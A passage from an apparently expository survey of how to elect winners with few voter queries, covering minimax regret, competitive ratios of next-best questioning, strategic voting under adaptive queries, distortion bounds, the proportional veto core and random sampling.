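In the four-voter example, before the extra question to voter 3, a's maximum regret is 2, because no rival can finish more than two points ahead of it. The maximum regret is 6 for b, 8 for c and 10 for d. Alternative a therefore has the smallest maximum regret, which Lu and Boutilier call the minimax regret. When the minimax regret reaches zero, the chosen alternative comes first in every completion, alone or tied, and questioning can stop. A group can also stop earlier, at any level of regret it considers acceptable.

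The alternative with the smallest maximum regret may not be a possible winner. Suppose five voters each give one point to each of their top two alternatives out of five. One voter's top two are a and b, and another's are c and b. The other three put b last and prefer a to d and c to e, but nothing else is known about their rankings. Alternative b gets two points however the rankings are completed. It can't win, because either a or c must come first on each of the last three ballots, so one of them gets at least three points. But b can trail the winner by at most two points, while a or c could trail by three. Lu and Boutilier see nothing wrong with choosing b. A group that would find b hard to defend can instead choose the possible winner with the smallest maximum regret.

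To choose the next question, the organiser looks at the current choice a and the rival w that could beat it by the most. If a voter's order for these two is unknown, the organiser can ask for it. If the voter is known to prefer w, the organiser can ask a question that could reduce the number of alternatives that may lie between w and a. If the voter prefers a, the organiser can ask a question that could show that more alternatives lie between a and w. The organiser picks the question that could reduce w's lead the most. In the example, asking voter 3 to compare a with c could reduce c's lead by four points.

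Lu and Boutilier tested this strategy under Borda on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 complete ballots for the twelve candidates in Dublin North. They compared it with choosing questions at random and with asking whichever question would reveal the most new pairs. The table gives the average number of comparisons per voter before regret reached zero.

| | Sushi | Dublin North |
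|---|---|---|
| Regret strategy | 11.82 | 18.57 |
| Most new pairs | 20.64 | 31.82 |
| Random | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Merge sort, full ranking | 25 | 33 |

The regret strategy needed 47 per cent as many comparisons as merge sort for the sushi data and 56 per cent for Dublin North. The reduction is slightly smaller against the best sorting methods, which can rank ten alternatives in 22 comparisons. Most of the reduction comes from choosing the right questions, since asking random questions with the same stopping test took almost as many comparisons as sorting.

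In Dublin North, regret fell to 18 per cent of its initial value after only 5.82 comparisons per voter. Before voters answer any questions, any candidate could be last on every ballot and a rival first on every ballot, so the initial regret is the full range of the Borda scale. The remaining 18 per cent means that the chosen candidate could still be about two places per ballot behind the best one, though the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

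The strategy saves more questions when voters agree more. Lu and Boutilier also generated electorates of 100 voters and 20 alternatives, with rankings scattered around a central one. The strategy needed more questions as the rankings became more scattered, and it needed nearly full rankings when all rankings were equally likely.

The strategy also asks one voter at a time and waits for the reply. If 1,000 voters each answered about twelve questions, at five seconds per answer, this would take more than sixteen hours. In their handbook chapter, Boutilier and Rosenschein describe a method by Kalech and colleagues in which all voters name their next choice in each round and the organiser applies the stopping test between rounds. In tests with up to 30 voters and 50 alternatives, the average voter had to rank 10 to 40 per cent fewer alternatives with this method.

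### Comparing an organiser with hindsight

A close contest may need many questions whatever the organiser does. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, therefore divide the number of questions an organiser asks by the smallest number that would have proved the result in hindsight. A method's competitive ratio is the highest value of this ratio over all possible electorates. With a competitive ratio of 2, the organiser never asks more than twice that smallest number.

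In this model, each question asks a voter for their next-best alternative, starting with their favourite. Answering one next-best question can take many comparisons. Finding a favourite among 20 proposals takes 19. If the organiser runs these as a balanced knockout, the favourite beats at most five proposals directly, and the second choice must be one of them, so finding it takes up to four more comparisons. The ratios below count next-best questions and do not carry over to comparisons.

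| Rule | Lowest competitive ratio an organiser can achieve |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 |
| k-approval, for k of 2 or more | k |
| Borda | At least 3, at most of order √m |
| Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner | Of order m |

For plurality, the organiser asks all n voters for their favourite. Even in hindsight, at least n/2 answers are necessary, because with fewer, more than half the voters would not have been asked, and they might all favour the same other candidate. The ratio of questions asked to questions needed in hindsight is therefore at most 2.

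To show that no method does better, suppose there are 1,001 voters. The first 500 to answer name a, and the next 499 name b. If the last two both name b, b wins by 501 to 500. The organiser must therefore ask at least 999 voters, whatever order they come in. But if a has 501 supporters, asking only them would have been enough. The ratio is 999/501, or about 1.99, and it approaches 2 as the electorate grows.

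Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top k alternatives. Asking all n voters for their top k takes nk questions. Shah and Yu prove that even an organiser who already knew the ballots would need at least n questions to confirm the winner, so asking everyone takes at most k times as many as necessary. In their worst case, alternative a comes first on all ballots but one, and its rival b comes kth on all but two, which leave b out of the top k and are the last the organiser reaches. With 1,000 voters, ten alternatives and k = 3, the organiser asks 3,000 questions when 1,053 would have been enough.

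### Borda and the pruning algorithm

Under Borda, there is a lower limit on the number of next-best questions. Each answer lowers by one point the highest score that the remaining alternatives can get on that voter's ballot, so after q answers in total, every rival can still reach at least n(m − 1) − q points. Questioning can stop only if the winner's score is at least that high, so q must be at least the number of points by which the winner falls short of a perfect score. If the city's winning proposal has a normalised score of 0.67, this limit is about 6.3 answers per resident out of 19, however the organiser chooses whom to ask.

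Asking everyone for their first choice, then their second, and so on can take far more questions than necessary. Suppose 500 voters rank a first and b second out of 20 proposals, and another 500 rank b first and a second. The last voter ranks a 19th and b 20th. After two rounds, a and b are level until the last voter names a in the 19th round. By then the 1,001 voters have each answered 19 questions, or 19,019 in total.

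Shah and Yu's pruning algorithm avoids this waste.

1. Ask each active voter for their next choice.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest score that each alternative can still reach.
3. Drop every alternative whose highest score is below another's lowest score.
4. Stop asking any voter who has already named all the alternatives that remain.
5. Repeat until no active voters are left. The remaining alternatives are the winners.

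In the example, a and b have at least 18,500 points each after two rounds, and no other proposal can reach more than 17,019, so only a and b can still win. All but one of the 1,001 voters have already named both. The last voter answers 17 more questions, and a wins by one point after a total of 2,019 questions instead of 19,019. The organiser still knows almost nothing about the order of the other 18 proposals. Shah and Yu's ratios apply only to finding winners, not to ranking all the proposals.

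Computing each alternative's score range separately gives exact results with next-best questions, unlike in the four-voter example. The alternatives a voter has not named can still come in any order, so a single completion can put the rival next and alternative a last.

The pruning algorithm has a competitive ratio of at most order m^(2/3), and in some electorates the ratio reaches order √m. A second algorithm guarantees a ratio of at most order √m in every electorate. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model, derived this improvement from an earlier version of the paper. The second algorithm looks for alternatives whose average place on the ballots could be 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, and computes the scores of the few that qualify at each stage. This works because confirming a winner with a poor average place takes many answers, even if the questions are chosen with the ballots already known.

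For an election of ordinary size, the constants matter more than the order of growth. With m alternatives, the second algorithm guarantees a ratio of at most 20√m, while asking every voter for a full ranking has a ratio of at most m. For 20 alternatives, these bounds are about 89 and 20, and the second algorithm's bound is the lower one only when there are more than 400 alternatives. The pruning algorithm's bound falls below m at about 48 alternatives and stays below 20√m until there are roughly 400,000.

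No method for Borda can have a ratio below 3. In the proof, 200 of 300 voters appear to have the ranking a, b, c, and the other 100 the ranking b, c, a, which would leave a and b tied at 400 points. But one voter's second and third choices are swapped, which makes a the sole winner. In the worst case, the organiser finds that voter last, after asking all 300 voters for two choices each, or 600 questions. An organiser who already knew the rankings could confirm that a wins with only the favourites of a's 200 supporters and two further answers. Shah and Yu leave open whether some method has a constant ratio for Borda.

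### Condorcet winners

For rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, such as Copeland, minimax, Kemeny and ranked pairs, the ratio grows in proportion to m. Shah and Yu prove this with an electorate in which w beats c by two votes. With 1,000 voters and 20 alternatives, 499 voters rank w first and c second. Another 497 rank the other 18 alternatives above both, and don't reveal whether they prefer w or c until their 19th answer. Only two of these 497 prefer w. In the worst case the organiser reaches those two last, so at least 496 voters must answer 19 questions each, or 9,424 in total.

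In hindsight, 613 questions would have been enough, one to each of the 499 voters who put w first and 19 to each of six others. As the electorate grows, the ratio approaches 19.

This result depends heavily on the type of question. An organiser who suspected the contest was between w and c could ask each of the 497 voters to compare those two directly, which takes one comparison per voter instead of 19 next-best answers. Shah and Yu say their guarantees apply only to next-best questions and suggest studying pairwise comparisons in the same way.

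### Results on real rankings

Real elections were much easier than the worst cases. Shah and Yu tested the pruning algorithm on complete rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, with at least 7,000 profiles for each of seven rules. The median ratio was typically close to 2 and did not clearly rise with the number of alternatives, even for Copeland and minimax. The algorithm did slightly better on Borda and slightly worse on veto.

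Pruning helped most under Borda. It made no difference under plurality, veto or approval of the top half, because an alternative that a voter has not yet named might still be in that voter's top k. The comparison between the algorithm and the calculation in hindsight is slightly unfair, because the algorithm has to find all tied winners, while the calculation only has to prove that one of them wins.

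A ratio of 2 doesn't show how much of each ranking voters had to reveal, because even the smallest possible number of questions may be large. In Lu and Boutilier's experiments, with next-best questions chosen by regret, voters named on average 3.40 of ten kinds of sushi and 5.47 of the twelve Dublin North candidates before the Borda winner was certain. Asking all voters in rounds raised these averages to 4.18 and 6.91.

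### What questions tell voters about each other

A question chosen using other people's answers can reveal something about those answers. If the city asks a resident late in the process to compare a with c, the resident may guess that these two are the front-runners. Someone who prefers a could then put c last on their Borda ballot, below proposals they like less. Lu and Boutilier acknowledge that a group of voters might exploit this information.

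Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this can turn honest voters into strategic ones. In their example, three voters use approval voting to choose between a, b and c, with ties broken at random. The third voter likes a best, values b a quarter as much, and places no value on c. Voting honestly means approving only a. The first voter is equally likely to approve only a or only c, and the second is equally likely to approve only c or both b and c. If everyone votes without knowing the others' ballots, the third voter does best by being honest, because also approving b could prevent a from winning.

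The organiser can question these voters most quickly by starting with the first. If the first voter approves a, the organiser asks the third voter next, and a second approval for a settles the result. If the first voter approves c, the organiser asks the second voter next, and asks the third only if the second approved both b and c. A third voter who is asked last can therefore work out that c has two approvals, b has one and a has none. If the third voter then votes honestly, c wins, but also approving b would give b an even chance of winning. The third voter's best ballot thus depends on when the organiser asks for it.

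One remedy is to collect complete ballots without letting voters know how many others have already voted. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that voters then face the same strategic situation as in an ordinary election. Hiding the number is difficult in practice, because voters can make guesses about it from the time when the organiser contacts them.

When questioning proceeds in small steps, a second remedy is to use what Conitzer and Sandholm call a nondivulging policy, in which the next question to a voter depends only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other people's answers may affect whether the organiser asks the question, but not what it is. Voters can then plan all their answers in advance, just as they would fill in a full ballot. As long as they learn nothing beyond their own questions and the order in which these come, the questioning creates no new reasons to vote strategically. The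 existing reasons remain, because by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule for three or more alternatives that is not a dictatorship can sometimes reward a dishonest ballot.

The restriction can make questioning less efficient. It rules out Lu and Boutilier's pairwise strategy, in which the other voters' answers determine which two alternatives a voter compares. It also rules out the elimination protocol for IRV, in which voters learn which alternatives remain. The organiser could instead ask voters whose favourite has been eliminated for their next choice until they name an alternative that remains, but some would have to name several eliminated alternatives first.

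Next-best questions satisfy the condition because each voter gets the same sequence and the organiser decides only whether to continue. Merge sort does too, since a voter's own answers determine every comparison. An organiser who wants to ask only pairwise questions can therefore use merge sort for each voter's ranking and use regret only to decide which voter to ask next.

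## How much is saved by accepting a nearly best result?

An organiser who tracks regret can stop once the chosen alternative trails the best by at most a few points, but nobody knows in advance when that will happen. Service and Adams studied how much less voters have to communicate, in the worst case, if the group agrees beforehand to accept any nearly best winner.

### Nearly the best score

Service and Adams divide the chosen alternative's score by the winner's. Under Borda and Copeland, this ratio is at most 1, and a group might accept any alternative with a ratio of at least 0.9. In the five-voter profile from the first section, b wins under Borda with 10 points. At that threshold, c is just acceptable with 9 points, but a is not with 6. Under Bucklin, lower scores are better, so the ratio is at least 1.

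For Borda, each voter sorts the m alternatives into k equal blocks, ordered from top to bottom, without reporting the order within a block. Setting k to 4/ε, rounded up, guarantees an approximation ratio of 1 − ε.

1. Two places in the same block are less than m/k apart, so each ballot leaves an alternative's points uncertain by less than m/k. Over n voters, its highest possible score exceeds its lowest by less than nm/k.
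2. The organiser picks the alternative with the highest possible score. Its true score is therefore less than nm/k below the true winner's.
3. The winner has at least the average score, n(m − 1)/2. As a share of the winner's score, the shortfall is less than 2m/(k(m − 1)), which is at most 4/k and so at most ε.

With 1,000 alternatives and ε = 0.1, each voter divides them into 40 blocks of 25. Naming the block for each alternative takes six bits, so a voter sends 6,000 bits, 30 per cent fewer than the roughly 8,500 needed for a full ranking. The proof slightly overestimates the shortfall, which for large m is close to 2/k instead of 4/k. The 40 blocks therefore secure 95 per cent of the best score, and 32 blocks, which take five bits each to name, secure 93 per cent.

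With blocks, the number of bits per alternative depends only on ε, whereas in a full ranking it grows with log m. The saving therefore becomes large only for very long lists. With a million alternatives, a full ranking takes about 18.5 bits per alternative, while the blocks still take six.

The city has only 20 proposals, so it cannot divide them into 40 blocks. Ten blocks of two secure 89 per cent of the best score, but finding them takes at least 52 comparisons per resident in the worst case, compared with 62 for a full ranking. The city therefore saves at most ten comparisons per resident by not asking which proposal comes first within each pair.

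### Why the saving cannot be much larger

Conitzer and Sandholm's fooling sets rely on near-ties, so a protocol that picks the wrong winner for a mixture of profiles may still pick an alternative with nearly the best score. Service and Adams therefore needed profiles whose mixtures change the scores by a constant share of the maximum.

In the construction, every voter ranks an alternative w in the same place, for example one worth a normalised Borda score of 0.7, while every other alternative averages about 0.5. The voters come in pairs, and for each alternative z in a certain group, a coin toss decides which member of the pair ranks z near the top and which ranks it near the bottom. Two profiles with different tosses can be mixed so that both members rank z near the top. With five profiles to draw on, this is possible for about 15 pairs in 16. At least one such z then scores above 0.85 while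 w stays at 0.7, so w has less than 83 per cent of the best score.

Service and Adams proved that these profiles exist without writing them out, by showing that a large enough random collection has the required property with positive probability. Their bounds compare with the exact ones as follows.

| Rule | Bits for the exact winner | Bits for a nearly best winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Order nm log m | Order nm, for any fixed ratio above 0.71 |
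| Copeland | Order nm log m | At least order nm, for any fixed ratio above 0.71 |
| Bucklin | Order nm | Order nm, for any fixed ratio |

The figure of 0.71 is 1/√2, which comes from two conditions in the construction. If w has a normalised score of s, the construction works for a ratio ρ only if 0.5/s < ρ before mixing and s < ρ afterwards. Both conditions can hold only if ρ² > 0.5. Service and Adams conjecture that lower fixed ratios also require order nm. They leave open whether Copeland has a method like the one for Borda.

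Under Bucklin, a group saves more than a constant factor only if it accepts a ratio that grows with m. The city could ask residents for only their top four proposals. If some proposal is in the top four on most ballots, the answers determine the exact winner. If none is, every Bucklin score lies between 5 and 20, so any proposal's score is within a factor of four of the best. This guarantee is very weak, since it allows a proposal with a score of 20, which at least half the residents rank last.

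### A nearly best winner and a reversed ranking

A high score for the winner does not mean that the aggregate ranking is nearly correct. An extreme example uses 190 residents, 20 numbered proposals and ballots divided into ten blocks of two. The proposals are paired like teams in a league, with 19 rounds of ten matches, so that every two proposals meet once. Each round supplies ten ballots. On each ballot, the round's ten matches fill the ten blocks, and they rotate from ballot to ballot so that each match occupies each block once. Within every block, the lower-numbered proposal comes first.

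Each proposal now appears in each block 19 times, so the organiser sees a complete tie. The true Borda scores fall in steps of ten, from 1,900 for proposal 1 to 1,710 for proposal 20. If the organiser breaks ties in favour of higher-numbered proposals, proposal 20 wins with 90 per cent of the best score, which meets the method's guarantee. But the aggregate ranking is the exact reverse of the true one, with a Kendall's tau of −1.

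A group that needs the whole ranking must therefore set a limit on errors in the ranking itself. A limit on the winner's score is not enough, especially when scores are close.

### Loss in total utility

Borda points measure only places on a ballot. To account for how much voters care about the outcome, another approach assumes that each voter attaches a numerical value, or utility, to every alternative. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) make each voter's utilities add up to 1, so that all voters count equally. A rule's distortion is the highest total utility of any alternative divided by the total utility of the rule's choice, in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 would mean no loss.

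Choosing by comparisons alone can produce a result with much less total utility than the best option. Suppose 500 of 1,000 residents prefer a to b, the other 500 prefer b to a, and the city picks a. Those who prefer a may value both options at about 0.5, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. Then a has a total utility of about 250 and b has about 750, three times as much.

Plurality can do far worse with 20 proposals. Suppose each proposal is the favourite of 50 residents, and x wins on a tie-break. If x's supporters are almost indifferent between all 20 and nobody else values x, its total utility is about 50 × 1/20 = 2.5. Suppose also that y's 50 supporters give it all their utility, and the other 900 residents split theirs equally between y and their favourite. Then y's total is about 2.5 + 50 + 450 = 502.5, or 201 times x's total. This ratio grows roughly as the square of the number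 of proposals.

Mandal and colleagues worked out how distortion falls as voters report more. The table gives their results for rules that make no random choices.

| Each voter reports | Bits per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a favourite | Under log2 m | No limit |
| A favourite | log2 m | Order m² |
| A favourite, and whether its utility exceeds 1/√m | log2 m + 1 | At most order m√m |
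| A full ranking | Order m log m | Order m² |
| A rough utility for every alternative | Order m log log m | At most a constant |

A full ranking takes far more bits than a favourite, yet it does not improve the distortion's order of growth. Rough utilities give lower distortion than a ranking and take fewer bits. With 1,000 alternatives, each voter places every alternative in one of eleven utility intervals. The lowest runs from zero to one millionth, and the top of each later interval is about four times its bottom. For each alternative, the organiser adds up the tops of the intervals voters chose, then picks the alternative with the highest total. Since this overstates utilities by a factor of at most about four, apart from negligible ones, the distortion is also at most about four. The reports take about 3,500 bits per voter, compared with 8,500 for a ranking.

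In *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff (2020) settled how many bits each voter must send for a distortion of d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is m/d if the organiser fixes the question in advance, and m/d³ if the organiser draws it at random before putting it to everyone. Doubling the accepted distortion therefore roughly halves the communication in the first case and divides it by eight in the second.

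These bounds assume that all voters get the same question. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff cite earlier work by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which voters get different questions and log2 m bits from each are enough for constant distortion.

An organiser who asks only pairwise questions cannot use this trade-off. However many comparisons voters answer, they reveal at most their rankings, which leave a distortion of order m². According to *Draw, Then Draw* (2026), a rule that picks the winner partly at random can reduce this to order √m, but no further. A lower distortion requires voters to put numbers on their preferences. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, considers this reasonable for software agents with economic aims but much less realistic for people choosing between politicians.

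### Distances and partial rankings

Kempe instead uses the spatial model from the second section, in which distortion compares total distances. The geometry limits how strongly preferences can differ, so full rankings can keep the distortion to 3. Kempe proves that if voters report only the alternatives in k places on their ballots, such as their top k, any rule without random choices has a distortion of at least (2m − k)/k.

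With 20 proposals and top-five ballots, this bound is 35/5 = 7. To see why, suppose every possible top five is equally common, in every order. Whichever proposal w the rule picks, a quarter of voters have it in their top five. Those voters could be at a distance of about 0.5 from every proposal. The other three quarters may all rank w last, so they could be at a distance of 1 from w and almost 0 from every other proposal. The average distance to w is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, which is seven times the average distance of 0.125 to any other proposal.

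Kempe also gives a version of Copeland's rule for top-k ballots with a distortion of at most 79m/k. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, 2021) lowers this limit to 6m/k + 1, which is 25 for the city's top-five ballots. The best rule's distortion for these ballots is therefore between 7 and 25. Both limits depend only on m/k, so the distortion stays bounded as the list grows if voters rank a fixed share of it.

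Kempe proves that if each voter sends a b-bit message about m alternatives, the distortion is at least (2m − 4)/b − 1, however the message is encoded. For 1,000 alternatives and 100 bits per voter, this lower bound is about 19.

This bound applies when voters send a single message and all use the same code. Asking voters more than once can greatly reduce the bits needed, as it did for instant-runoff voting. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, point out that the existing rule Plurality Veto achieves a distortion of 3 with about 2 log2 m bits per voter. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing one point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points. The last alternative to lose all its points wins.

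In the five-voter profile, a and c start with two points each and b with one. Voters 1 and 2 remove c's points, voters 3 and 4 remove a's, and b wins. In the city, a resident needs at most 19 comparisons to find a favourite and 19 more to find the proposal to veto. The total of 38 is well below the 62 needed for a full ranking, but residents have to cast their vetoes one after another.

Chen and colleagues reduce the waiting by running smaller contests in parallel. In a three-round version for the city, each resident first names a favourite, and the organiser splits the 20 proposals into four groups of five. Residents whose favourite is in a group then rank that group's five proposals, and Plurality Veto picks the group winner. Finally, everyone ranks the four group winners, and Plurality Veto picks the overall winner. Each resident makes at most 19 + 7 + 5 = 31 comparisons. The distortion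 limit rises from 3 to 5, because each extra level of contests can add 2.

### The proportional veto core

A minority may fare badly even when the total distance is small. In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed a different standard, which gives every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. A group can block an alternative if all its members prefer the same set of other alternatives to it, and that set's share of all alternatives plus the group's share of all voters exceeds 100 per cent. The proportional veto core consists of the alternatives that no group can block.

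In the five-voter profile, voters 3, 4 and 5 all rank a last. They make up 60 per cent of voters and prefer 75 per cent of the alternatives to a. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the three voters can block a, even though it ties for first place under plurality. Voters 1 and 2 can block d in the same way, because they make up 40 per cent of voters and prefer 75 per cent of the alternatives to d. No group can block b or c, so both are in the core and either meets the standard.

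*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to the Habermas machine, an AI system that writes statements for a divided group and uses a voting rule to choose one. In one example, a system writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. Under the machine's voting rule, the insult could win if a slight majority preferred it. Under the veto core, just over 1 per cent of voters can block it if they all prefer the 99 neutral statements.

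However, the number of alternatives a group must agree on depends on what else is on the list. Chooi and colleagues stress that the source of the statements must therefore be broadly acceptable to voters.

### Finding a member of the core

When there is one more alternative than there are voters, the voters can find a core member by taking turns to strike out their least favourite remaining alternative. The last one left is in the core. With 19 voters and 20 alternatives, the first voter needs 19 comparisons to find a least favourite, the second needs 18, and so on, for a total of 190. Full rankings would take 62 comparisons per voter, or 1,178 in total.

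Chooi and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to nm. Their counting argument uses kn + 1 alternatives, for any whole number k. With that many alternatives, a single voter can block any of their bottom k, so an alternative in the core cannot be in any voter's bottom k. The ballots have nk such places in total, one fewer than the number of alternatives, so there may be only one alternative that is in no voter's bottom k.

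Imagine an opponent who makes up the voters' answers as the organiser asks for them, keeping them consistent. Once an alternative has featured in n/4 comparisons, the opponent puts it in some voter's bottom k and tells the organiser so. Suppose the organiser has made fewer than nm/32 comparisons.

1. Each comparison involves two alternatives, so at most m/4 alternatives have reached n/4 comparisons. All of these are out of the core.
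2. For any other alternative, the organiser has asked fewer than n/4 voters about it.
3. The opponent has filled only some of the bottom places. More than n/4 voters still have room there when n is large, so at least one of them has never faced a question about this alternative.
4. That voter may rank it in their bottom k, so the organiser cannot be sure that it is in the core.

A longer proof raises the bound to nm/2 when there are n + 1 alternatives. In this proof, the organiser must distinguish between two kinds of electorate. In the first, every voter ranks a second to last and each other alternative comes last on exactly one ballot, so the core contains only a. In the second, one voter has swapped a with the alternative below it, and that alternative is now the only one in the core. For 19 voters and 20 alternatives, the bound is 190 comparisons, so the striking-out procedure is the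 best possible in that case. More generally, Chooi and colleagues' method takes about 3.33nm comparisons.

The city has many more residents than proposals, but a similar procedure works. Each of the 20 proposals starts with 50 points. Each of the 1,000 residents in turn removes one point from their least favourite of the proposals that still have points, and the last proposal with points left is in the core. No resident needs more than 19 comparisons. The proofs of the lower bound use electorates with more alternatives than voters, so they do not show whether fewer comparisons would be enough for the city.

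Chooi and colleagues also simulated debates on six political topics, using a language model to generate 100 voters' rankings of 100 statements. They applied each voting rule to only 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured how far groups' veto power would have to shrink before no group in the full electorate could block the rule's choice. On abortion, the average was 0.1 percentage points for a veto procedure, 0.8 for Borda and 8.7 for plurality. Picking a statement at random averaged 6.1, and plurality did worse than random on all six topics.

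Membership of the core, like a high Borda score, protects only the choice of winner. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the veto to every position, with a weaker requirement lower down the ranking. Listing the alternatives in reverse order of elimination meets this requirement if voters remove small amounts in regular rotation. It can fail if voters use up their vetoes in a different order, even though the winner is still in the core. A group may be able to keep each of several disliked alternatives out of a high position but not stop them from filling the top places together. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore define a stronger version that limits how many of those alternatives can take the top places.

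### What each standard gives the city

The following table compares the standards for 1,000 residents and 20 proposals.

| Standard for the winner | What the city can rely on | Comparisons per resident, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best Borda score | No proposal has more points | 62 |
| Nearly best Borda score | At least 89 per cent of the highest score | Between 52 and 62 |
| Distortion of 3 | Total distance at most three times the minimum | 38, with vetoes in turn |
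| Distortion of 5 | Total distance at most five times the minimum | 31, in three rounds |
| Proportional veto core | No group can block the winner | 19, with vetoes in turn |

The distortion limits hold only if the spatial model fits the residents' preferences. The Borda and veto standards don't need that assumption, but they can conflict. Suppose ten voters rank four alternatives. Seven rank alternative a first, three rank it last, and the remaining places are spread as evenly as possible. Alternative a has 21 Borda points and no other has more than 14, so only a has a nearly best score. But the three voters who rank a last make up 30 per cent of the electorate and prefer 75 per cent of the alternatives to it, so they can block it. More comparisons would not resolve this conflict, because it exists even when every ranking is complete.

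## How many comparisons are needed when each voter answers only a few?

Most of the procedures so far require questioning nearly every voter, so the number of answers grows with the electorate. Pollsters avoid this by sampling people at random, because the sample size they need depends on the accuracy they want and hardly at all on the size of the population. A city of 200,000 residents could likewise draw a random sample of them, show each person a few random pairs, and compute a ranking from the answers.

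### Estimating every pairwise share

Suppose the city has ten proposals and wants to know what share of its residents prefer a to b. It asks N randomly drawn residents and uses the share in the sample as its estimate. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

chance of an error of ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

The limit holds whatever the true share is. If the city accepts a failure with probability δ, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for N, which gives

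N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, N is ln(40)/0.005, or 738. Pollsters usually quote 385 for the same accuracy because they use an approximation that works well for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it is guaranteed to hold for samples of any size.

Ten proposals make 45 pairs, and the city wants all 45 estimates to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough if each fails with probability δ/45. Then N is ln(90/0.05)/0.005, or about 1,500 answers per pair and 67,500 in all. Going from one pair to 45 only doubles the answers needed for each pair, so most of the increase in the total comes from the number of pairs.

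The 67,500 answers could come from 67,500 residents who answer one question each. Alternatively, the city could ask 1,500 residents to rank all ten proposals. Each ranking gives an answer for every pair but takes at most 22 comparisons to produce, so the total falls to 33,000. One resident's answers to different pairs are not independent, but the calculation only requires independence between residents.

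Full rankings from a random sample of voters can also be used with plurality or instant-runoff voting, whose winners cannot be determined from unlinked pairwise answers. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2015) analyses this method for many common voting rules. The organiser runs the election on a few randomly chosen ballots and predicts that the sample's winner will win the full election.

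None of this helps a small group. If an association has 1,000 members, sorting all their rankings takes at most 22,000 comparisons and gives exact shares.

### Estimating Borda scores

A Borda ranking takes far fewer answers because the city doesn't need to know each share accurately. A proposal's normalised Borda score is the chance that a random resident prefers it to a random rival, so the city can estimate the score directly from random pairs.

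Suppose each resident in the sample sees all ten proposals, divided at random into five pairs, so that each proposal wins or loses against one random rival. There are then ten scores to estimate instead of 45 shares, so N is ln(20/0.05)/0.005, or about 1,200 residents. Each resident answers five questions, for a total of about 6,000 comparisons.

Each pair gets only about 133 of these answers, enough to estimate its share to within about 17 percentage points. The scores are more accurate because each combines answers from nine pairs.

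*Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) studied a simpler version, in which the organiser draws a new voter and a new pair for every question and counts each alternative's wins. Some alternatives come up more often than others, and the proof uses a looser inequality. It shows that at most (2m/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) comparisons are needed, about 48,000 in this example. In both versions, the number of comparisons grows like m log m for a fixed error and doesn't depend on the number of voters.

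Lee and colleagues tested their method on data from Finland, where the Ministry of the Environment had invited the public to help rewrite a law on off-road traffic. The 308 participants judged proposals on 41 topics, with two to fifteen proposals per topic. The researchers replayed the answers in random order and recorded how many it took for the average error to fall to 0.05. The number was close to 191m − 517 for m proposals, or about 1,400 for ten. This is much less than 6,000, partly because it is an average and not a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence. For most topics, the researchers did not have everyone's complete ranking, so they measured the error against all the collected answers instead.

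The Finnish participants spent longer on each question than the five seconds assumed for the city's website. Lee and colleagues fitted a line to the times and estimated that ranking two proposals took about 17 seconds and ranking six took about a minute. A ranking of six carries more than nine times as much information as one comparison, so the time per bit fell by nearly two thirds. An organiser with only a minute of someone's time may therefore learn more from one ranking of six than from three or four separate pairs.

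### The cost of near-ties

If every estimated score is within 0.05 of the true one, the estimates put two proposals in the right order whenever their true scores differ by more than 0.1. Closer proposals may be ranked in the wrong order. For example, if the true scores are 0.58 for a and 0.50 for b, the estimates could be 0.53 for a and 0.55 for b.

The smallest gap between neighbouring Borda scores is at most one point per ballot. With ten proposals, that is 1/9, or about 0.11, on the normalised scale, and the gap reaches that size only if all residents rank the proposals identically. The 6,000 comparisons therefore guarantee the whole order only if residents are almost unanimous. Otherwise, they guarantee only that any two proposals placed in the wrong order have close scores.

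To separate closer proposals, the city has to reduce the error, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the accuracy.

| Error in each estimate | Comparisons for all 45 shares | Comparisons for ten Borda scores | Borda scores in the right order if they differ by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17,000 | 1,500 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 67,500 | 6,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 422,000 | 37,500 | 0.04 |
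| 0.01 | 1,690,000 | 150,000 | 0.02 |

The city can reduce the number of comparisons by sampling in two stages. If the first 6,000 or 7,000 comparisons leave only two proposals close together, each further question can pair one of those two with a random rival. Separating scores that differ by 0.02 then takes about 57,000 comparisons in total instead of 150,000. If two scores are equal, no sample can determine their order, and the city would do better to announce a tie.

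Near-ties require at least as many comparisons under rules based on majorities. Under Copeland, one pair that splits 51–49 can decide the winner, so the city needs to estimate that split to within one percentage point. Lee and colleagues also give a sampling method for finding an approximate Condorcet winner, but the number of comparisons it needs grows with 1/ε⁴, because the organiser has to put each sampled pair to a whole panel of voters.

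### What the random draw has to provide

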